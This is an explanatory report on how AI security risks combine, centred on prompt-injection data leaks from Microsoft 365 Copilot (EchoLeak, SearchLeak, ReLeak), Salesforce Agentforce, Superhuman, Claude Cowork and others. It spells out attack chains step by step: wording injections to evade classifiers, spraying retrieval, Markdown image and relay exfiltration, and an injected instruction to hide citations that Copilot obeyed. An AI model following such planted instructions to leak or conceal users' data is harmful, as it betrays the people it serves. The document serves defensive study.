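# How AI security risks combine: prompt injection, data leaks, weak APIs and model theft

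## What it means for AI security risks to interact

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads its user's mail and files, leak confidential data. The email made Copilot put the data into the web address of an image. When the user's own software fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers that May and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

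No single step in that sequence did the damage. Companies routinely receive email from strangers, the assistant is meant to read files, and chat windows routinely load images. Security researchers call such a sequence an attack chain, because the result of each step makes the next one possible. A step's precondition is whatever must already be true for that step to work.

Published lists of AI risks mostly describe attacks one at a time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. This works well for explaining each attack but less well for showing how one leads to another, though the taxonomy does mention a few of these links.

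### One stream of tokens

A large language model builds an answer by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A company that builds a product on a model writes standing instructions for it, known as the system prompt. The user then types a request. If the product looks things up, it adds the web pages, emails or files it finds to the same text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

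If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, a candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may well comply. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It is a case of prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. This injection is "indirect" because the text is in content that the model reads.

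A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to do what its training or rules forbid. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complains that many now take it to mean tricking a chatbot directly. The distinction matters when attacks are chained because it changes who the victim is. A jailbreaking user works against the provider's rules, whereas an indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the user.

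Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so the database never reads that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this remedy does not work for prompt injection.

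According to that paper, SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate commands from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C goes further, arguing that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

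Developers try to separate instructions from information by wrapping each piece of text in a tag that gives its role: system, user, tool output, or the model's own reasoning trace (the step-by-step text it writes before its answer). The model is supposed to use these tags to decide which text to obey, so that it can use information from a web page without following instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags work this way inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn only the differences the tags caused.

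They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifiers gave passages from the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. Without any tags, the average was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the passages' style overrode the label, and the averages were 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text.

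Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, the team planted forged reasoning in prompts, then reworded it to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is better evidence that role confusion helps attacks succeed than the correlation alone. The models dated from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

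Engineers draw a trust boundary wherever data passes between parties or parts of a system that they trust to different degrees. For example, a stranger's email and a company's internal files belong on opposite sides of a trust boundary. Once both are in the model's input, nothing reliably separates them. Delimiters and role labels are useful but create no hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

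*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The proof does not rule out solutions that use different architectures, or controls outside the model that decide which text may authorise an action. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem" as of June 2026. Poireault (2026) covered Fogel's talk in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

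### What an API returns, and what an agent adds

An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model or server and receive answers. The caller sends text and some settings, and receives text. Some APIs return more, such as the probabilities the model assigned to candidate next tokens, and some let the caller raise or lower those probabilities. Developers have good uses for these numbers, but attackers can use them too, because a list of precise probabilities reveals far more about the model's internals than a single word does. Vassilev and colleagues list limiting these outputs as a possible defence, but warn that this can interfere with legitimate work.

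An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as search, email or code, to carry out a task. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt, runs whatever tool the model's output specifies, and adds the result to the next prompt. Each turn of this loop can bring in text from outside and send information out.

If a chatbot has no tools, a prompt injection can ordinarily make it disclose information only in its reply. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent can pick an outside destination and send the data there. Moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

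### Three things people call model theft

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquired in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. An outsider who breaks into the server can steal them, and so can an insider. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish such an identical copy from a model that an attacker derives by sending queries and studying the answers.

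Model extraction means deriving a model from its answers. An attacker can target either the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, or its behaviour. To recover parameters, the attacker chooses queries whose answers reveal something about them, then works backwards. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even building a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. Partial recovery has succeeded, however. They also cite an attack on commercial language models that revealed the width of the models' internal representation and the contents of one layer, up to symmetries that leave the answers unchanged.

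Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require this algebra. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is called "adversarial" when the model's owner has forbidden it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation produces a different model, with different weights, that has some of the original's abilities.

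Different kinds of model theft require different defences. Securing file servers does not stop fraudulent customers, and hiding token probabilities does little to stop someone who needs only the model's text output to train a copy.

### Four kinds of interaction

| Kind of interaction | Example |
|---|---|
| One attack supplies another's precondition | An attacker extracts a model's weights, then uses them to design stronger attacks on it |
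| One weakness or attack raises another's likelihood or damage | Broad access to email turns a successful injection into a leaked mailbox |
| Several attacks share one cause | Web pages and emails can both hijack an agent, because instructions and data share a stream |
| A defence against one risk worsens another | Training a classifier to resist doctored inputs makes it easier to tell whose records it learned from |

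When one attack provides what a later one needs, stopping the first also stops the second, unless the attacker has another route. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". An attacker who knows a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect, while an outsider has to guess and query the model.

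Data leaks can have the same structure. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, argue that researchers should analyse a privacy leak as a chain rather than as an isolated injection. In a controlled test on ChatGPT, they used a web page to redirect it from its task, a jailbreak to get past its usual refusal to leak personal data, and a web request to send out an invented birthday. The injection alone would often have ended in a refusal. They also note that an attacker could replace the injection step with a better technique without changing the rest of the chain.

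Reasoning about how risks combine can easily overstate the danger, because evidence that each step of an attack can work is weaker than evidence that someone has carried out the whole attack. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents, a later message activates it, and the agents use their permissions to destroy data and backups. Published work demonstrates the individual mechanisms, but in a review of evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence.

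In looser interactions, an attack could happen anyway, but something else makes it more likely or more harmful. For example, Vassilev and colleagues report that attempts to extract memorised training data from a model tend to succeed more often when the attacker already has specific details to start from. A small leak of such details can therefore make a larger leak more likely.

A model's permissions affect how much damage an attack can do, and testing the model by itself will miss this effect. David C defines the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. According to Matsuoka, a model with a hidden malicious policy may be inert if it has no authority to act, while a clean but modestly susceptible model can cause substantial harm if its software gives it too much authority.

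Attacks that look unrelated can share a cause. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and an agent's stored memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four attacks to the same flaw. A defender who treats such attacks as independent will underestimate how often they succeed together.

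Vendors can also block an attack without fixing its underlying cause. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data-stealing prompt injections by June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took out. That protects users from the demonstrated attack, but the model can still follow a planted instruction, and a new tool may open another route.

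A defence against one risk can increase another. Adversarial training teaches a model with deliberately altered inputs so that small changes are less likely to fool it later. But it also makes membership inference easier, where an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, this could reveal that the person has the disease. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that two properties underlie such side effects: overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation of individual records. A defence that changes either property also changes the model's exposure to attacks that exploit it.

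Most of this evidence concerns classifiers rather than language models with tools, and even for classifiers it is patchy. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for studying these interactions, adds that adversarial training can worsen fairness risks and notes that a comprehensive evaluation is still missing. Some defences leave related risks unchanged. Differential privacy protects training data by adding carefully measured noise during training, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, it offers no guarantee against model extraction.

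*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a clearer example for language models. A model that encounters an injected instruction can execute it, process it as part of the material, or ignore it. Earlier benchmarks measured only whether the model executed the instruction, so ignoring it counted as a success. But a model that drops every sentence that looks like an order while translating a letter resists the injection and fails at the translation. In a summary of suspicious emails for a security team, the missing sentence might be the one the team needed to see.

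## How a planted instruction becomes a data leak

A stranger's instruction can leak private data only if the model that reads it can also reach that data and send it somewhere. In June 2025 Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. If an agent has all three, anyone who can get it to read their text may be able to make it leak its user's files.

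### Why removing one condition is enough

Suppose an assistant reads its user's mail, reads web pages and can load images from any address. If it loses access to the mail and all other private data, a malicious page can still make it send a request to the attacker's server, but the request will contain nothing worth stealing. If it keeps the mail but reads only text its user wrote, an attacker has nowhere to plant an instruction. If it reads both mail and web pages but can't send anything out, a planted instruction may spoil its answer, but the attacker receives nothing.

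The conditions are broader than they sound. An inbox counts as both private data and untrusted content, because strangers can write to it. Willison treats any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, even one that only loads an image or displays a link for the user to click. Microsoft (2025), in a description of its own defences, adds a subtler route. If an outsider can observe whether the assistant has used a certain tool, a planted instruction can leak one bit of information by making the assistant use the tool or not.

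A single product can meet all three conditions. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of GitHub's official connector, which lets an AI assistant work with code stored on the site. Researchers at Invariant Labs posted a request on a public project, where anyone can post. The assistant read it, looked through the owner's private projects, and published descriptions of them in a proposed change that anyone could see. Willison does not mention a fix.

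Willison argues that the easiest condition to remove is usually the assistant's ability to send data out. An assistant loses most of its use if it can't read private files or outside text, but less if it can't contact arbitrary servers. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the setting doesn't stop injections from reaching the model or distorting its answers.

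A defender has to remove the condition completely. Willison objects to filters that catch 99% of injections, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Microsoft similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails.

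Probabilistic defences have improved greatly. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, all 720 injection attempts against its coding agent, Claude Code, failed. Willison still wants more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or run commands can do damage on a stranger's instruction even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to its user's colleagues. The messages come from the user's real account, so they pass the usual checks for forged senders.

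### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Users of this compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the company lost its billing information.

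Hardy could not trace the problem to any one line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the compiler gained the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to write there.

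Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output has to pass the compiler a capability for the file that will receive it. Ordinary users have no capability for the billing file, so they can't direct debugging output there even if they know the file's name.

An AI assistant can be a deputy in the same sense. Microsoft points out that indirect injection relies on the assistant having the same access as its user. A stranger who can't open the user's files can write text that directs the assistant to open them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report on the Copilot flaw, compares the model to a "suid" program on Unix, which runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it.

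Hardy's remedy only partly works for language models. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate parts of its code, so programmers could give each part the right authority. A language model has no such separate parts, and its requests don't reliably show whose text led to them. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers should limit what the models can do.

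David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then use internal files. In early 2025, Copilot could put content from such an email and internal files into the same answer.

### How the EchoLeak email reached the model

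When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, then puts whatever looks relevant into the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can use a company's Copilot, so the attacker in EchoLeak could not ask it anything and could only send an email.

The email first had to get past ordinary mail security, which looks for spam and malware. Reddy and Gujral assume it would, because it was plain text with no malicious attachment. According to Ravia, the attack worked from any sender's address. Once the email was delivered, Copilot could find the attacker's words in the victim's mailbox.

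Microsoft's XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifiers were supposed to catch such text before it reached the model. The researchers evaded them by writing the instructions as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Colleagues and clients often ask for documents by email, so it is hard for a classifier to recognise an injection from the wording alone. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train such classifiers, are scarce. Once the email was past the classifiers, Copilot might retrieve it like any other document.

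For EchoLeak to work, the attacker's email had to turn up in a search by Copilot. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim never had to open the email or click on anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began when the victim asked about a subject that the email mentioned. An attacker who couldn't predict the question needed an email that would match many possible questions.

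Search systems of this kind often represent each passage of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|) and equals 1 when they point the same way. The software retrieves the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A short email has only one vector, so it matches only a narrow range of questions.

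Ravia's team got round this with what they call "RAG spraying", in which an attacker can send many emails, or one long email that the software splits into passages, each with its own vector. The team first considered making copies of the same instructions with random character changes. Using an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors, they found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall as low as 0.7, which is lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They expected a language model to understand the altered copy anyway.

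But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether its search relied on vectors at all, so they chose a simpler method. They wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings about common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics.

No barrier at this point separated outside text from internal files. File permissions didn't help, because the employee was entitled to see everything Copilot retrieved. Reddy and Gujral describe this mixing as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. The attacker relied on retrieval to place the email's text next to the company's data in the model's input.

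The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address. Anything in the input could leak, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched, but files it had not fetched were safe for the moment. An employee who asked about parental leave in a new chat would have exposed less than one who asked halfway through a conversation about a planned merger.

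Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia argues that defenders need a term this specific, and compares it with "stack overflow", which helped engineers design a targeted protection against one kind of memory error. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name. The term will be useful if software can detect when a stranger's email refers to data outside the email. Ravia says Aim built such a guard but gives no figures for how well it works.

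### How the data got out

Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attacker had to get the data out through the reply. Copilot writes replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window converts into formatted text, links and images. In the most common kind of Markdown link, the address comes straight after the words the reader sees. Microsoft's software removed external links of this kind before the user could click them.

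Markdown also has a reference style, in which the link has a label and its address goes on a separate line. Microsoft's redactor did not recognise this style, so a link with stolen data in its address could appear in the reply. The attacker's server would record the address, including the data, only if the victim clicked the link.

They removed the click by asking for an image instead. Markdown images have the same two styles, and the redactor had the same gap. A browser loads an image as soon as the page displays it, so the victim's browser would send the data automatically.

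The next defence, a Content Security Policy on Copilot's web page, worked at first. The policy lists the domains from which the page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. The researchers could still make the browser send out stolen data, but only to domains on the list.

Several of the listed domains belonged to large Microsoft services, and the researchers searched these for a function that would fetch another web address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

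The policy failed because it controls only the browser's requests, and the final request came from a Microsoft server. Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. But Ravia says the browser would not follow redirects when loading an image, so the researchers needed a service that would make the request for the browser.

Copilot normally cites the documents it has used, and a citation might have led the victim to the strange email. The email therefore included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot obeyed. The data would have leaked without this instruction, but the victim would have had a better chance of noticing. According to Reddy and Gujral, the result would have looked like a broken link or image.

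### Report, fix and severity

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Its co-founder, Adir Gruss, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security issues in May. Microsoft finished the fix that month, and customers did not need to install anything. Aim waited for the fix before publishing the details on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was unusually long for a fix, and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

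The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. In the record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, which counts as high.

Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database agree that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no login or action by the user. Both also rate the loss of confidentiality as high. But Microsoft also judged that the flaw let an attacker affect things beyond the vulnerable component's security authority, and that it allowed some tampering with data. The database accepted neither judgment. Under the scoring formula, the first judgment alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the second would raise it to 9.3. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether Copilot and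 the data it reads fall under one security authority or two.

An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, lists exploitation of EchoLeak as "none", and Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. A victim would have seen few signs of an attack, so a lack of complaints would not be strong evidence by itself. Microsoft ran the servers and was in the best position to check, but did not explain in its statement how it had checked.

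Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison considers it an extended version of the earlier attacks on other products. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at malicious material or could steal only limited kinds of data.

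### Which single fix would have been enough?

Blocking any one step would have stopped the exact attack Aim demonstrated. But attackers look for ways around a fix, as the researchers did when they moved from links to images and from SharePoint to Teams.

| Fix | Effect on EchoLeak | What an attacker could try next |
|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier to recognise the email | Keeps that email from the model | Reword the email |
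| Remove external links and images in every Markdown style | Leaves no usable address in the reply | Find a way to send data before the redactor runs, or without Markdown |
| Close the Teams relay | Blocks the automatic request | Use the SharePoint relay, or wait for the victim to click a link |
| Allow images only from domains with no relays | Blocks every automatic image request | Wait for the victim to click a link |
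| Keep outside email out of answers about internal matters | Separates the instructions from the data | Plant text in a source that counts as internal |

The smallest sufficient fix was probably a redactor that recognises every variant the chat window will convert, because the link and image versions both depended on the same gap. Covering every variant is hard, and Ravia lists several reference-style ones that got through. Reddy and Gujral suggest instead allowing only a small, safe subset of formatting and dropping the rest, which also removes variants the developers overlooked.

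Microsoft says it blocked data theft through Markdown images after a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and that it looks for related flaws whenever it fixes one. It therefore had reason to expect variants such as EchoLeak, which used the same technique with different punctuation.

Keeping outside email away from internal data would have dealt with the problem earlier in the chain. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table of defences, they list this one as failing against zero-click exfiltration, probably because separation doesn't stop data from leaving if an instruction gets in by another route. They tested neither claim experimentally, since they worked only from public information, and they describe the table as theoretical.

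Strict separation would also prevent an employee from using Copilot to compare a client's email with an internal contract. Reddy and Gujral propose using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user asks. They note that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

The same table lists human approval as blocking most of the steps, but evidence from coding agents is discouraging. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Approving an image in a chat window is a different task, but people would face that request more often and with less reason to be suspicious.

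Customers could not have fully fixed the problem themselves. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files and control whether Copilot uses them, which could have reduced what leaked, but the attack would still have been possible.

A single fix gives lasting protection only if it removes one of Willison's three conditions altogether. Copilot could leak data through links, images and relays, so closing one of these routes was not enough. Microsoft says it assumes that some injections will succeed and designs its products so that those injections do no harm.

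A year later, in June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another leak from Copilot, which required one click on a link. The browser loaded an image before Copilot's clean-up step had run, and Bing, another Microsoft service on the allowed list, relayed the data. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too, numbered CVE-2026-42824, though some web pages wrongly give it EchoLeak's number.

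## The routes data takes out, and how often the attacks succeed

In 2026 researchers got private data out of Copilot again, and also out of an email program and a sales database. Each attack began with text that misled a model but used a different route to get the data out.

| Leak, and when it became public | Where the instruction came in | What carried the data out | Data exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
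| Superhuman, January 2026 | A stranger's email | A Google form on a domain the program allowed | Text of dozens of other emails | Fixed |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), June 2026 | A link the victim clicked | An image request that Bing passed on | An email title in the demonstration; potentially any mail or files Copilot could search | Fixed |
| SalesBleed (Salesforce Agentforce), September 2026 | A public form for sales enquiries | A web address that got past Salesforce's link filter | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses | Fixed by 21 September |
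| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), December 2026 | A stranger's email, even if unread | Bing, a generated file, or Copilot's tool for running code | Confidential data the user could access | Fixed between 17 September and 15 November |

### Allowed domains that accept data from anyone

Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. If a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, a stranger's email could make it send out the contents of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Willison explains in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that the program's Content Security Policy allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, and a form will save answers included in a web address.

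The assistant therefore only had to write an image link whose address would submit the attacker's form, filled in with the stolen text. When the user's software requested the image, Google stored the text where the attacker could read it. EchoLeak, by contrast, had needed a Microsoft server to forward the data to the attacker.

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, had a similar gap in the same month. By default it could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's API. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor planted an instruction containing their own API key, which identifies the account behind a request. The agent then uploaded the user's files to the researchers' account. Willison does not say whether Anthropic changed this.

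Google's coding tool Antigravity had an even more obvious gap in November 2025. Its default list of allowed sites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Google acknowledged that data theft through prompt injection was a known issue and said it was working on a fix.

These lists name domains, but a domain can serve millions of unrelated people. Before allowing one, a developer needs to know whether any part of it lets a stranger receive data. This is hard to check for a domain as large as Google's, and the answer can change whenever Google adds a feature.

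### SearchLeak and the check that ran too late

Copilot's search page reads its query from the web address. Copilot treated that query as instructions as well as search terms, so an attacker could put a prompt in a link and send it to the victim. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, which Varonis says is why tools that screen for suspicious links let it through.

This entry point bypasses some of the defences against planted emails. Lowering a model's privileges while it reads outside text would not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request. For that defence to work, the software would have had to treat the web address as outside text.

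Microsoft expected that a reply might contain dangerous HTML, the code that browsers turn into pages. Once a reply was complete, Microsoft's software wrapped the HTML so that the browser would show it as plain text. But Copilot displays a reply while the model is still writing it, so the browser reached the image code and requested the image before the software had wrapped anything. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

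The browser would load images only from approved domains, which included Bing's. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The attacker's image request went to Bing and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the stolen text in it, and Bing's servers fetched that address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to make a request for them.

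The demonstration stole only the subject line of an email, but that can be enough to break into an account. Many services email login codes to their users, and the subject line in Varonis's example contained one. Varonis recommends cleaning a reply when the browser displays it, and checking every approved domain for features that fetch addresses supplied by users.

### Salesforce and the same form a year apart

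Companies use Salesforce's software to keep track of their customers. A company can put a Salesforce form on its website for sales enquiries, and each enquiry goes straight into the company's database as a "lead". Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, may later read.

Researchers at Noma Security used this form in September 2025 in an attack called ForcedLeak. Salesforce's policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received data about the company's leads on their own server. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and added a filter called Trusted URLs to stop the agent from producing links to unapproved domains.

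A year later, Zenity Labs got past the new filter through the same form, in an attack it named SalesBleed. The filter mishandled some domain endings and character sequences, according to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026). An employee only had to ask Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent then looked up other records and put their contents into a web address.

Accounts differ on what happened next. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes exfiltration through DNS, the system computers use to find the server for a domain name. Whoever runs the name server for a domain can see which names under it other computers look up. If one of those names contains stolen text, the lookup leaks it even if no page loads.

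Antipov instead describes the browser loading an image from the attacker's server. Both accounts may be right, since a browser has to look up a domain before loading an image from it.

Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. Antipov compares this with a September 2026 flaw in Kiro, a coding tool, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it. In SearchLeak, too, the protection the user saw came after the leak.

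The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to Zenity, as quoted by Poireault, they could have asked for anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The planted lead also stayed in the database, so the attacker got another chance each time someone asked the agent about it.

Zenity found a second way to get data out, through Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack automatically fetches any posted link to show a preview. If Agentforce posted a link with stolen data in its address, Slack sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

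Agentforce could also reply in Slack discussions without asking for confirmation or making clear who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages from inside the company.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the filter in mid-August, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the whole chain no longer worked. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's approval by default.

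### ReLeak and three more exits from Copilot

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click, found by the team behind the EchoLeak discovery, now at Cato Networks. The attacker again sent an email and waited for Copilot to retrieve it when answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against injection blocked none of the three attacks.

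One attack sent an image request through Bing, much as SearchLeak had. Microsoft closed this route on 15 November, about five months after Varonis published SearchLeak. Either the earlier fix had left Bing usable as a relay, or the researchers had found another way to use Bing.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The planted instruction made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and sent the data out. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Someone watching only the chat window or the browser's traffic would have missed it.

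The most direct attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot run Python programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allows no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Companies can give the same interpreter to agents they build themselves, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

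Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August. It fixed the sandbox first, on 17 September, but took until November to fix the file and image routes. Customers did not have to install anything.

### Ordinary flaws, and exits without one

In most of these attacks, attackers misled the model but got the data out through an older kind of software flaw, such as server-side request forgery, which has been known for over a decade. Bing's image feature would do little harm if people sent it only the addresses of pictures they wanted to look up, but an attacker who could get Copilot to write private text into the address could use the feature to steal mail.

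Varonis argues that SearchLeak needed all three of its parts. The injected prompt put image code into the reply, the race condition kept that code active, and Bing let the attacker get past the browser's restrictions. A security team that assessed each flaw separately could easily have rated them all as minor.

Engineers know how to fix ordinary flaws, but vendors keep adding features that create new routes for data to get out. Cato's researchers make this complaint about Copilot, whose new features for showing images, writing files and running code also created new ways to leak data. A year after EchoLeak, they concluded that "too little progress has been made", Faisal reports.

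An attacker can sometimes get data out without exploiting a conventional flaw. Anthropic gave its Claude chat app a tool for opening web pages, but the tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. If a planted instruction told Claude to add private data to an address, the tool would not open the resulting address.

In July 2026 Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of letters. On the site, Paul told Claude that to get in, it had to spell out the user's name by following the links. Claude did so, and the site's owner could read the name from the order of the page requests.

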